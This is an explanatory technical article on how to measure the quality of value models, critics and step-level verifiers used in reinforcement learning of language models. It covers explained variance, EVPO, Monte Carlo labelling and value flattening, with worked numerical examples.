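# Measuring the quality of value models and step-level verifiers for language-model reasoning

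## What do value models and step-level verifiers predict, and what would make one good?

Language models solve mathematics problems, write programs and answer multi-part questions by producing a chain of intermediate steps before a final answer. Researchers train other models to assess the unfinished chain. A value model takes a partial answer and predicts how likely the language model is to finish the task successfully from there. A step-level verifier takes the same partial answer and predicts whether its steps are sound. Both output a score, often using the same kind of network, and researchers sometimes use one in place of the other. However, a model can be good at one of these predictions and bad at the other.

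### Text generation as a decision process

Value models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, apply its terms to text in the usual way. The policy, π, is the language model that writes the answers. The state, s_t, is the prompt plus every token (a word or word fragment) written so far. The action, a_t, is the next token, which is added to the end of the text to form the new state. Rewards are zero until the answer ends, when an automatic check of the final answer gives R = 1 if it is right and R = 0 if not. The return, G, is the total reward for one finished answer, so here G = R. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treat each whole line of reasoning, rather than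 each token, as one action. The definitions below work for either kind of action.

The state value is the expected return when a given policy continues from a given text:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G \mid s_t\,]$$

With a reward of 0 or 1, this value is the probability of success. The superscript marks the policy, because the same half-finished answer can have a high value for a strong policy and a low one for a weak policy. The value can't be observed directly, since one finished answer gives only a single 0 or 1. A Monte Carlo value estimate improves on that by sampling several fresh continuations from the same text and taking the share that succeed. With eight continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is still about 0.18, and each position requires eight more generations. Training runs therefore usually use a network, called the value model or critic, to predict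 the value in one pass.

### From predictions to advantages

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which usually trains a critic alongside the policy. An action's advantage is the expected return after the action minus the state value before it, so it measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average from that state. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old level in a single update.

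Since nobody knows the true advantage either, PPO estimates it from the critic's predictions V. The building block is the one-step residual

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ discounts later rewards (Li and colleagues set it to 1). Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up these residuals with shrinking weights:

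$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At λ = 0, the advantage is just the first term, r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). In the middle of an answer, where the reward is zero and γ is 1, this is the change in the critic's prediction. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the discounted sum of actual rewards minus V(s_t). With a single reward at the end and γ = 1, this is G − V(s_t), as Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *EVPO*.

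Suppose an answer has three steps and fails, and the critic predicts 0.5 before the first step, 0.6 before the second and 0.2 before the third. The advantages are then:

| λ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.20 |

At λ = 0, the first step gets credit and the second gets most of the blame. Apart from the final failure, this assignment depends only on the critic's predictions. At λ = 1, all three steps get blame because the answer failed.

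The choice of λ also determines how a bad critic affects the policy update. With λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline subtracted from the return. Because this baseline depends only on the text before the action, even large errors in it don't bias the update. The update is still noisy, because the return also depends on every later token. Lower values of λ reduce this noise, but the critic's errors can then bias the update. Averaging over more samples also reduces the noise, but it doesn't remove the bias.

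Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of answers and sets the advantage of answer i to

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{G_i - \text{mean}(G)}{\text{std}(G)},$$

with the mean and standard deviation running over the group. If two answers out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25, every token of a successful answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and every token of a failed one gets −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the reward gives the policy nothing to learn from. The attraction is partly memory. A critic is typically as large as the policy itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts two sets of model weights to hold under GRPO where PPO needs three.

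The group mean is a Monte Carlo value estimate for only one state, the prompt alone. GRPO applies that estimate to every token of the answer. To improve on the group mean, a critic has to make predictions that get better as the answer unfolds.

### Process reward models and their labels

The most common step-level verifier is the process reward model (PRM), a network trained to score each step of an answer. The older outcome reward model is trained only on whether the final answer was right. Uesato and colleagues trained both kinds to make a prediction after every step, but with different labels. The outcome model's label at each step is whether the whole answer ended correctly, so its score estimates the probability of reaching a correct final answer from that step, which is the state value for the policy that wrote the training answers. The PRM's label is whether the steps so far are correct.

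No simple program can check the steps of an informal solution, so the first PRM labels came from people. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. The steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built PRM800K, a much larger set with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their annotators marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. For most of the data collection, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step.

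In both schemes, a person reads the step and decides whether it is sound, but that decision is not purely about truth. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the right solution could no longer be reached without undoing it. The requirement of progress in PRM800K also depends a little on what can follow the step.

Human labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with Monte Carlo continuations. It defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". A separate language model, the completer, finishes the solution several times from that step (eight in their setup). The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any continuation does and 0 otherwise. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process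 Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation with a binary search. The method cuts a failed solution in the middle and samples continuations from the cut. If any continuation succeeds, it searches for the error in the second half, and if none does, in the first. For a solution of M steps, the number of positions to sample from grows with log M instead of M.

The third source of labels is a prompted judge, a general language model asked to check each step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They also tried a filter that keeps a solution only when the judge and the Monte Carlo labels place the error at the same step. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses QwQ-32B to label answers that draw on document searches. That judge must also decide whether each reasoning step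 adds new and useful information, which is less clear-cut than whether a sum is right. Because a judge doesn't need to sample continuations, its labels depend on how well it can check mathematics rather than on how well some policy would continue the solution.

### Soundness and the probability of success

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. A simple arithmetic example shows how much the two can differ.

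The problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 40, which sum to 820. One attempt begins, "Pair the numbers: 1 + 40 = 41, 2 + 39 = 41, and so on, which gives 40 pairs." This step is wrong because forty numbers make 20 pairs, and a solver who continued from 40 pairs would get 1,640. But if the formula n(n + 1)/2 appeared so often in the policy's training data that the next line is 40 × 41 / 2 = 820 in nine out of ten continuations, the state value after the wrong step is 0.9.

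Another attempt begins, "Add from the left: 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10." Every statement is true and the method works, but 36 additions remain. Suppose the policy keeps using this method, gets each addition right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It then reaches 820 with probability 0.95³⁶, or about 0.16, so the step has a low value even though it is sound.

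If the policy instead gets each addition right 999 times in 1,000, the value of the sound step rises to about 0.96, even though the text of the step is the same. The value of the pairing attempt might fall close to zero under a policy that was never trained on the formula. Changing the policy does not affect whether either step is sound.

This difference affects training. Suppose the first policy has a value of 0.8 at the bare prompt. If we treat each opening as one action, with λ = 0 and a perfect critic, the false count of pairs has an advantage of +0.1 and the correct running total has an advantage of −0.64, so PPO would reinforce the false statement. The critic is still accurate, because the reward depends only on the final answer and the policy reaches the correct answer more often after the false statement.

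A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels has the same preference. Its soft label is a Monte Carlo value estimate with the completer as the policy, so a network that fits soft labels well is a value model for the completer. A hard label marks a step "correct" if at least one of N continuations succeeds. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − V)^N, which for a given N depends only on the value V. With eight continuations, the false count of pairs gets the label "correct" almost every time, while the correct running total gets it about three times in four. The binary search also misses the false step, because continuations from that step succeed and the search moves on to the text after it.

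Other labelling rules change the threshold but keep the same dependence. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies a PRM to software tests, labels the first step of an answer positive if at least half of its continuations succeed. With accurate estimates, that rule would mislabel both openings of the sum.

Wang and colleagues argue that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result, so a step with the potential to get there is a good step. They accept that the labels will contain some noise. Success and soundness nearly coincide if the completer rarely recovers from a mistake and rarely fails after a sound start. But noise is only part of the problem, because more continuations would shrink the sampling error and still leave the false count of pairs at 0.9. The approximation also gets worse as completers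 get better at repairing errors and as problems get harder to finish from a sound start.

### Different jobs, different standards

None of this makes value the wrong target. It depends on what the model is for.

A verifier used to find errors should judge whether each step is sound, regardless of whether some policy would have recovered from a mistake. Uesato and colleagues give the example of teaching, where wrong final answers are easy to filter out but right answers with faulty steps are much harder to catch. The verifier has to identify which step contains the mistake, and it needs a cut-off to turn its scores into verdicts.

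A reranker scores finished answers to the same problem and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Halving every score would not change the choice. The rule for combining step scores into an answer score can change that order. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest. An answer with ten steps at 0.95 each scores about 0.60 by multiplication and 0.95 by the minimum. A shorter answer with one step at 0.7 and the rest at 1 scores 0.7 under both rules, so multiplication picks the shorter answer and the minimum picks the longer one. Best-of-N accuracy, the usual test of a reranker, checks only the final answer of the chosen solution.

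In search, the model scores unfinished answers. Beam search, for example, extends a few of the highest-scoring partial answers (three, in the work on software tests) and drops the rest. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) covers this and several other search methods. If the aim is a correct final answer, state value is the natural score, measured for the policy that will write the continuation, and the false count of pairs is a fine place to continue from. If the search compares partial answers of different lengths, a score of 0.6 must also mean the same thing at step two as at step nine.

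A model can also supply the reward for training the policy. Wang and colleagues reward the policy during PPO at the end of each step, according to the PRM's score. Uesato and colleagues sample 96 candidates for each next step, keep the highest-scoring one, and train the policy to imitate the resulting answers. Both methods move the policy towards whatever scores well, so it can learn behaviour that a consistent error in the scores favours. Training demands more of the model than reranking does, because it can push the policy into producing kinds of text that were not in the model's training data.

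A baseline, by contrast, is only subtracted from the return, so it does not need to judge whether the steps are sound. It needs to predict the current policy's returns on the text that policy writes, and a critic that was accurate earlier in training can be out of date after enough updates. A PPO run already records the predictions and returns needed to check this. The standard summary is explained variance, 1 − Var(return − prediction) / Var(return).

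## What does explained variance say about a critic during PPO?

Explained variance (EV) compares the critic's predictions on a batch of answers with the returns that those answers went on to receive:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - \hat V(s))}{\text{Var}(G)}$$

Exact predictions make the numerator zero and give an EV of 1. A critic that outputs the same number for every state has an EV of 0, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a variance.

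The number also depends on the tasks and on the policy. To separate these influences, write each return as G = V^π(s) + u. Here u is the sampling noise, the part of the outcome that depends on tokens the policy has yet to write, and for any given state it averages zero. Write the critic's prediction as V̂(s) = V^π(s) + e(s), where e is the critic's error. Let σ_V² be the variance of the true state values across the batch, σ_u² the average variance of the sampling noise, and σ_e² the variance of the critic's error. Then Var(G) = σ_V² + σ_u². In the numerator the true value cancels, leaving u − e. If the critic's error is independent of the sampling noise, the variance of u − e is σ_u² + σ_e², and so

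$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_u^2} = \frac{\sigma_V^2 - \sigma_e^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

Pan and colleagues derive this form and state the independence assumption. The assumption is reasonable if the critic predicts the returns in the batch before training on them. A critic that has already trained on them may have fitted some of the noise, which would make its EV too high.

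A constant error drops out of the formula. A critic that predicts 0.2 too high everywhere has the same EV as it would without the offset, although its mean squared error (the Brier score, when the outcome is 0 or 1) is higher.

### The ceiling and the zero point

For a perfect critic σ_e² is zero, and EV equals σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_u²). This reaches 1 only if the state already determines the return. Suppose we measure EV at the prompt, before the policy has written anything, and half the prompts are easy and half are hard. The best possible EV depends on how far apart the two halves are:

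| Success rates | Variance of true values | Sampling noise | EV of a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

An EV of 0.04 is the best any critic can do on the first set of prompts but a very poor result on the third.

EV has no lower limit, and it turns negative when the variance of the critic's error exceeds the variance of the true values. Subtracting the critic's prediction from the return then adds more variance than it removes, so a constant would be a better baseline.

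A critic with negative EV can still have learnt which prompts are easier. For the prompts with success rates of 60% and 40%, a critic that predicts 0.9 for the easier ones and 0.1 for the harder ones ranks them correctly. But its errors of 0.3 in each direction have a variance of 0.09, against 0.01 for the true values, so its EV is (0.01 − 0.09) / 0.25 = −0.32. Shrinking its predictions far enough towards 0.5 would make the EV positive without changing the order.

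### Pooled batches and single prompts

For the prompts with success rates of 90% and 10%, a critic that predicts only the prompt's success rate outputs 0.9 throughout every answer to an easy prompt and 0.1 throughout every answer to a hard one, whatever the policy writes. Its EV over the pooled batch is 0.64.

If we compute EV separately for each prompt, it is 0. All answers to an easy prompt have the same prediction, so subtracting it from their rewards leaves the variance at 0.09. The same is true for the hard prompts. The pooled EV of 0.64 came entirely from differences between prompts, and GRPO gets that information without a critic. The mean reward of eight answers to an easy prompt estimates the 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.11. A critic can therefore have a high pooled EV even if its predictions barely change within an answer, a problem Li and colleagues call value flattening.

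An EV of 0.64 can also come from a critic that does distinguish good partial answers from bad ones. Suppose the policy succeeds on a single prompt half the time. At the prompt, even a perfect critic has an EV of 0, because every attempt starts from the same state and gets the same prediction. By the middle of the answer, half the attempts have a value of 0.9 and the rest have a value of 0.1. A perfect critic's EV at that point is 0.64, and the group mean explains none of that variance. By the last token, the text may have settled the outcome, in which case a perfect critic's EV is 1.

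*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) applies the law of total variance to the returns of a single prompt. The variance of those returns equals the average variance that remains once the first t tokens are fixed, plus the variance of the state values across the different texts at token t. The second term divided by the total is the highest EV a critic can reach within that prompt at token t. This ceiling rises along the answer, so the same critic will look better when EV is measured near the end than near the start.

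Many training runs calculate one EV over all tokens. Long answers then count for more than short ones, and the sample looks larger than it is. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) computed EV this way while using PPO to train a 122-billion-parameter language model on Linux terminal tasks. Each batch holds 512 attempts, each with roughly 10,000 tokens that the policy trains on, so there are about five million predictions but only 512 separate final returns.

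### Targets that contain the critic's own predictions

Some training code compares the critic with a target other than the actual return. In PPO with GAE, the critic's usual training target is the advantage plus the old prediction, Â_t + V̂(s_t). The verl library, for example, computes advantages and these "returns" in a single function. With γ = 1 and one reward at the end, the target at λ = 1 is the actual return G. At λ = 0, it is the critic's prediction one token later, except at the final token, where it is the reward. Intermediate values of λ mix the two.

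As an extreme example, suppose the same prompts, with success rates of 90% and 10%, all get 1,000-token answers, and the critic has the prompts the wrong way round. It predicts 0.1 throughout the answers to easy prompts and 0.9 throughout the answers to hard ones. Its EV against the actual returns is −1.92. Against targets with λ = 0, its EV is about 0.995, because the prediction equals the target at 999 of the 1,000 tokens. At λ = 0.95, EV is still about 0.95, because the target consists almost entirely of the critic's own prediction except near the end of the answer.

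A high EV against such targets therefore shows mainly that the predictions agree with one another. Computing EV against the actual returns avoids this problem, whichever λ the training uses. Yang and colleagues used GAE returns with λ = 1, so their figures are not affected.

### Averages, undefined values and floors

Large training runs spread a batch over many processors. Yang and colleagues compute both variances over the whole batch, warning that computing EV on each processor and averaging the results gives a biased estimate. For example, if one processor holds only the 90% prompts and another only the 10% prompts, the critic that predicts each prompt's success rate has an EV of 0 on both, so the average is 0, although its EV over the whole batch is 0.64.

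Small groups can also leave EV undefined, because Var(G) is zero when all returns in a group are equal. With eight answers to a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time, this happens in about 43% of groups. Software handles this case in different ways. By default, the *explained_variance_score* function in the Python library scikit-learn replaces the undefined value with 1.0 if the predictions are perfect and with 0.0 if they aren't. A score of 0.0 can therefore mean either that the returns didn't vary or that the critic explained none of their variance. Averaging EV over prompts mixes these substituted values with real ones.

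The *explained_variance* function in Ray, a library for distributed reinforcement learning, sets every value below −1 to −1. A critic with an EV of −30 that is improving quickly would therefore appear as a flat line in the log.

### EVPO: using the sign of EV to choose a baseline

Explained variance policy optimisation (EVPO), a method from Pan and colleagues, trains a critic as PPO does but uses it as the baseline only when EV is positive. When EV is zero or negative, EVPO subtracts the mean return of the batch instead, as GRPO does.

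They treat the choice as a problem for a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining two noisy estimates of the same quantity. The quantity here is the true state value, and the two estimates are the critic's prediction and the batch mean. The variance of the critic's error is σ_e². The batch mean gives the same number for every state, so its error varies as much as the true values do, which is σ_V². The best weight on the batch mean is then

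$$K = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_V^2}$$

PPO corresponds to K = 0 and GRPO, apart from its division by the standard deviation, to K = 1. Nobody can compute K during training, because both variances depend on the unknown true values. But EV is positive exactly when σ_e² is smaller than σ_V², and so exactly when K is below one half. EVPO therefore rounds K to 0 when EV is positive and to 1 when it is negative. The variance of its advantages is σ_u² plus the smaller of σ_e² and σ_V², so it is never higher than with K fixed at 0 or 1.

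This guarantee covers the variance of the advantages at one training step, not the success rate of the trained policy, which also depends on which answers the policy explores and on the size of its updates. The guarantee also assumes the true EV is known, but the method only estimates it from a finite batch. Pan and colleagues give no bound on how often the estimate has the wrong sign.

The choice between pooled and single-prompt batches matters here too. Suppose a critic's errors on the 90% and 10% prompts have a standard deviation of 0.2 and vary from answer to answer. Its pooled EV is (0.16 − 0.04) / 0.25 = 0.48, so a pooled rule would use the critic and get advantages with a variance of 0.13. Subtracting each prompt's success rate would give a lower variance, 0.09. Within each prompt, EV is −0.44, so the rule would correctly reject the critic. The EVPO algorithm avoids this mistake by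 deciding prompt by prompt. Its formula has one critic value per answer and doesn't specify the token position at which that value is taken. The position can't be the prompt itself, because all answers to a prompt share that state, so EV would always be 0 and the method would never use the critic.

#### The interventions

Some evidence for a link between EV and learning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, here on a 6 × 6 grid. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on it with ordinary PPO and computed EV over all 128 episodes of each training step, rather than prompt by prompt. EV stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 steps. During those steps, the policy's gradients were unusually large, and its success rate was low and unstable.

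That is only a correlation, so they also intervened in training. In one experiment, they replaced the critic's output with the batch mean for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a 4 × 4 frozen lake and often slips sideways. The critic kept training in the background. In another, they trained the critic alone for 200 steps before the policy's first update. Both changes made learning faster and steadier on both games. However, the critic-only training used 200 steps' worth of extra episodes, which are not counted when runs are compared by number of policy updates. The batch-mean replacement used no extra episodes, so it is cleaner evidence that an untrained critic was harming learning.

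The remaining intervention made a good critic worse. Pan and colleagues trained a policy and critic on FrozenLake until they converged, then added random noise to every output of the critic and continued training for 150 steps. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, compared with an average state value of about 0.5. Success fell further at each level and collapsed completely at 10. This is strong evidence that a noisy critic can damage the policy, but much weaker evidence about the EV at which the damage begins. Returns of 0 or 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers EV by at least 4. Three of the four noise levels therefore push EV far below zero, and only the weakest could leave it near zero.

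Pan and colleagues tried switching at explained variance thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and zero gave the best success rate. With higher thresholds, training went normally at first but collapsed later, when the policy needed a baseline that differed between states. With lower thresholds, the untrained critic slowed the early steps.

#### The four tasks

The main comparison adds WebShop, in which the model has to find and buy a product that fits a description, and competition mathematics, for which the policy was the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two further methods appear beside PPO and GRPO. StarPO-S is a version of PPO that discards the episodes with the least variation in reward, and DAPO is a version of GRPO that, among other changes, resamples groups in which all returns agree. The scores are success rates on validation tasks:

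| Task | Before training | PPO | StarPO-S | GRPO | DAPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.139 | 0.314 | 0.455 | 0.156 | 0.162 | 0.604 |
| FrozenLake | 0.133 | 0.611 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.207 | 0.684 |
| WebShop | 0.025 | 0.252 | 0.178 | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.303 |
| Mathematics | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.371 | 0.379 | 0.385 | 0.416 |

EVPO ranked first on every task, including mathematics, where the methods without a critic beat PPO. Its use of the critic also changed during training as the theory predicts. On Sokoban, WebShop and mathematics, it often used the batch mean instead of the critic at first, then did so less and less. On FrozenLake, this trend reversed around step 80, when the policy stopped improving.

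The sizes of the gains are less certain than the ranking suggests. Each score is the best that a method reached at any point in training, which favours methods with fluctuating results or more evaluations. On Sokoban, PPO and EVPO trained for 500 steps and the other methods for 400. Each evaluation used only 32 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. EVPO's lead over DAPO in mathematics is 0.031, equal to the gain from solving a single problem on every attempt instead of never. The lead on Sokoban is large enough that the small test set alone is unlikely to explain it. Pan and colleagues also chose the learning rates by how much PPO improved on the untrained model and used the same rates for the other methods, so GRPO may not have had its best settings.

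### Warming up the critic in T1

T1 reports some of the most extreme EV values on record for a language model. Yang and colleagues started one run with an untrained critic, and EV began at −33.6 and was negative in 30 of the 58 steps they logged. An EV of −33.6 means that the differences between the returns and the critic's predictions had 34.6 times the variance of the returns themselves. Each return is either 0 or 1, so if a tenth of the attempts succeeded, for example, those differences would have a standard deviation of about 1.8.

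The main run started with a critic that had already trained for one pass through an earlier collection of 14,601 tasks. The critic adjusted for two batches before the policy began to learn. Explained variance was never negative in this run and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86.

Warm-up is a plausible cause of much of this difference, at least at the start, since a critic with random outputs cannot predict returns. But the two runs also differed in their tasks, starting policies and rewards. The run with the untrained critic gave a reward of 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, while the main run gave the number of automatic checks the attempt passed, divided by 20. The median task had four checks, which limited its return to 0.2, while a task with 20 checks could return 1. A critic could therefore explain part of the variance by recognising from the instructions that a task has many checks,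 without judging the attempt. The size of this part is unknown, because each batch contained only one attempt per task and EV within a task cannot be computed from a single attempt.

Yang and colleagues also found that EV can improve without the policy's reward improving. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, they raised the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times that of the policy, and EV rose from −39 to +0.11. A higher critic learning rate also brought the first positive EV forward from step 50 to step 30. The policy's reward stayed flat in all these settings. Their explanation is that a critic can only learn to predict the returns it receives, so if most hard tasks return zero, predicting those returns better does not reveal partial progress.

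They note that the best benchmark scores in the main run, at steps 70 and 110, came when EV was highest. They infer that the largest usable gains arrive only once the critic predicts well. A single run is weak support for this, especially since the score had already risen by 6.8 percentage points in the first ten steps.

### When the policy changes

Each training run computes EV on answers from its own current policy. As the policy changes, the variance of the true values and the sampling noise also change, so EV can rise even if the critic has not improved.

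One of the methods Zhou and colleagues tested, HL-Gauss PPO, has a critic that predicts a distribution over 101 possible scores rather than a single number. On FrontierCS, a set of programming problems with graded scores, the critic's EV approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed. This is probably because a broken policy tends to fail in the same way each time, which makes its returns easy to predict. On question answering with a search engine, the same method kept a positive EV while the policy's performance declined. Zhou and colleagues conclude that EV needs to be read together with the task scores.

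They also found that a critic that improves quickly doesn't always end up best. They split each batch of 512 answers into between 1 and 16 smaller batches for the critic's updates, and adjusted its learning rate to match. With more splits, EV reached zero sooner, but later in training the runs with four and eight splits had the highest EV.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between training methods. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares PPO with a modified method, with one run per method at each of two model sizes. Both methods train the critic on final returns with λ = 1, and the modified method had a higher average EV late in training at both sizes. The paper suggests that the modified method's updates led the policy into situations whose outcomes are easier to predict, and it warns that the higher EV doesn't by itself show that the critic is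 more accurate.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) computes EV on held-out attempts every 50 PPO steps, so the critic can't score well by fitting the noise in its training returns. However, EV still depends on the policy. To compare two critics fairly, we would need to test both on the same answers, at the same token positions, and against the actual returns. Even then, a critic trained alongside a different policy from the one that generated the answers would be at a disadvantage, because it learnt that other policy's state values.

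## Can a critic with good overall scores miss where an answer goes wrong?

Explained variance compares each prediction with the return of one finished answer, which is the same at every position in that answer. Suppose an answer's state value is 0.8 before a bad step and 0.1 after it, and the answer fails. The return is 0 both before and after the bad step, so it doesn't show where the answer went wrong. To check whether a critic's predictions dropped at the right step, researchers need estimates of the state value before and after it.

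### Reference values from repeated continuations

A Monte Carlo value estimate, based on K fresh continuations by the same policy, has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}},$$

where p is the true state value. The standard error is largest at p = 0.5. For a change between two positions it is larger still, because both estimates are noisy:

| Continuations per position | Standard error of a value of 0.5 | Standard error of a change near 0.5 |
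|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Eight continuations are enough to detect a fall from 0.8 to 0.1, which is about four standard errors, but not a fall from 0.55 to 0.45. Even with 256 continuations, that smaller fall is only a little over two standard errors.

The noise also inflates any error measured against the estimate. If the critic predicts v, the expected squared difference is (v − p)² + p(1 − p)/K. With 16 continuations and p = 0.5, a perfect critic would appear to have a squared error of about 0.016. This addition is the same for every critic tested on the same states, so it doesn't change their ranking on average, but it makes relative improvements look smaller. If one critic's true squared error is 0.02 and another's is 0.01, the measured errors are about 0.036 and 0.026, a reduction of 28% instead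 of 50%.

Values near 0 or 1 need fewer samples to estimate precisely, so Li and colleagues start with 128 continuations and add 64 at a time, up to 256. They stop early if the 95% confidence interval extends no more than 0.04 to either side of the estimate. For states with values between roughly 0.12 and 0.88, the interval is still wider than that after all 256.

### High explained variance and poor choices between steps

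Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *VinePPO*. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on competition mathematics and estimated the value of each reasoning step from 256 continuations. The critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks. They computed it against these Monte Carlo estimates instead of single returns, so the randomness of individual outcomes barely lowered the highest explained variance a critic could reach.

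They then sampled five possible next steps from the same partial answer and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest reference value. Random choice would be right 20% of the time. The critic's accuracy stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly.

These results are compatible because explained variance was measured across easy and hard problems together, while the five candidate steps all belong to the same problem and follow the same text.

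Some of the wrong choices may have been between steps of nearly equal value, where sampling noise can decide which one counts as best. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely changed the chance of success. But on the same test, their own method, which estimates values from fresh continuations (nine per state by default), identified the best step with high accuracy, so the differences must often have been large enough to detect.

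One example shows the kind of error a critic should detect. Given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, the problem asks for g(4). The policy's second step tries to find f(x) when x = 4, but it should look for the x that makes f(x) equal 4. The estimated chance of success falls by 0.6 at this step and doesn't change afterwards. In another example, the estimated chance of success changes by −0.3 and +0.4 on two correct lines of routine fraction arithmetic. If those estimates used nine continuations each, the standard error of a change would be about 0.24 when the chance of success is near 0.5, so noise could explain much of both changes.

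The critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the reference value up to 65% of the time, but its errors grew towards the end of answers. It often gave high predictions to states that were almost sure to fail and low predictions to states that were almost sure to succeed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the errors grow because early steps resemble the training data, which lets the critic rely on memorization, while later steps vary more.

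In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Math-Shepherd*, examined only whether a critic's predictions move in the right direction. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO and tested its critic at five points in training. At each point, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts. The researchers estimated the value at nine positions in each answer, using 128 continuations per position, and checked whether the critic's predictions rose and fell with these estimates. The directions matched 50.34% of the time at the first test and 45.91% at the last, slightly worse than chance. When one answer wrongly stated that x = 0 was the only solution, the estimated value fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

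Noise in the reference signs pulls every critic's agreement towards 50%, so a low score could partly reflect that noise rather than the critic's mistakes. At the last checkpoint, only 1,339 of 4,096 pairs of neighbouring positions had an estimated change larger than one standard error. But noise doesn't seem to be the main cause of low agreement, because in a separate comparison with a fixed policy, excluding the smaller changes raised the standard critic's agreement only from 50.5% to 51.2%.

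### Value flattening

Li and colleagues use the term "value flattening" for cases where the true state value changes sharply within an answer but the critic's predictions stay nearly level. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on mathematics problems and made Monte Carlo estimates of the value at 19 positions in each of 64 answers, using the actual outcome at the end. In plots of individual answers, the Monte Carlo values rise and fall sharply while the critic's predictions are much flatter, for both correct and incorrect answers and at several stages of training.

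Li and colleagues chose those answers because their values changed a lot, so the plots don't show how common the problem is. Comparing changes in value between neighbouring positions gives broader evidence. The Monte Carlo changes cover a wide range, while the critic's cluster around zero. Noise would spread out the Monte Carlo changes even if the true values were constant, but it is too small to explain the large ones. With at least 128 continuations per position, the standard error of a change is at most about 0.06.

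The researchers also trained critics on increasingly large mazes in the game FrozenLake. The value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from it, so they could compare predictions with true values. As the maze grew, predictions varied less between neighbouring squares and became less accurate. But they kept the training configuration fixed, so the larger mazes may have needed more training. Flattening can therefore occur outside language models, but the test doesn't establish that a large state space causes it.

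During training, a critic can get better at distinguishing successful answers from failed ones while its predictions become flatter within each answer. Li and colleagues averaged the critic's predictions over each answer and computed the AUC, the probability that a successful answer has a higher average than a failed one. They also computed the share of the variance in predictions that comes from changes within answers. Under standard PPO, AUC rose during training while the within-answer share fell.

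A critic can get a high AUC without any information about individual steps. On the earlier batch of prompts with success rates of 90% and 10%, the critic that predicts only each prompt's success rate has an AUC of 0.90, even though its prediction stays the same throughout each answer.

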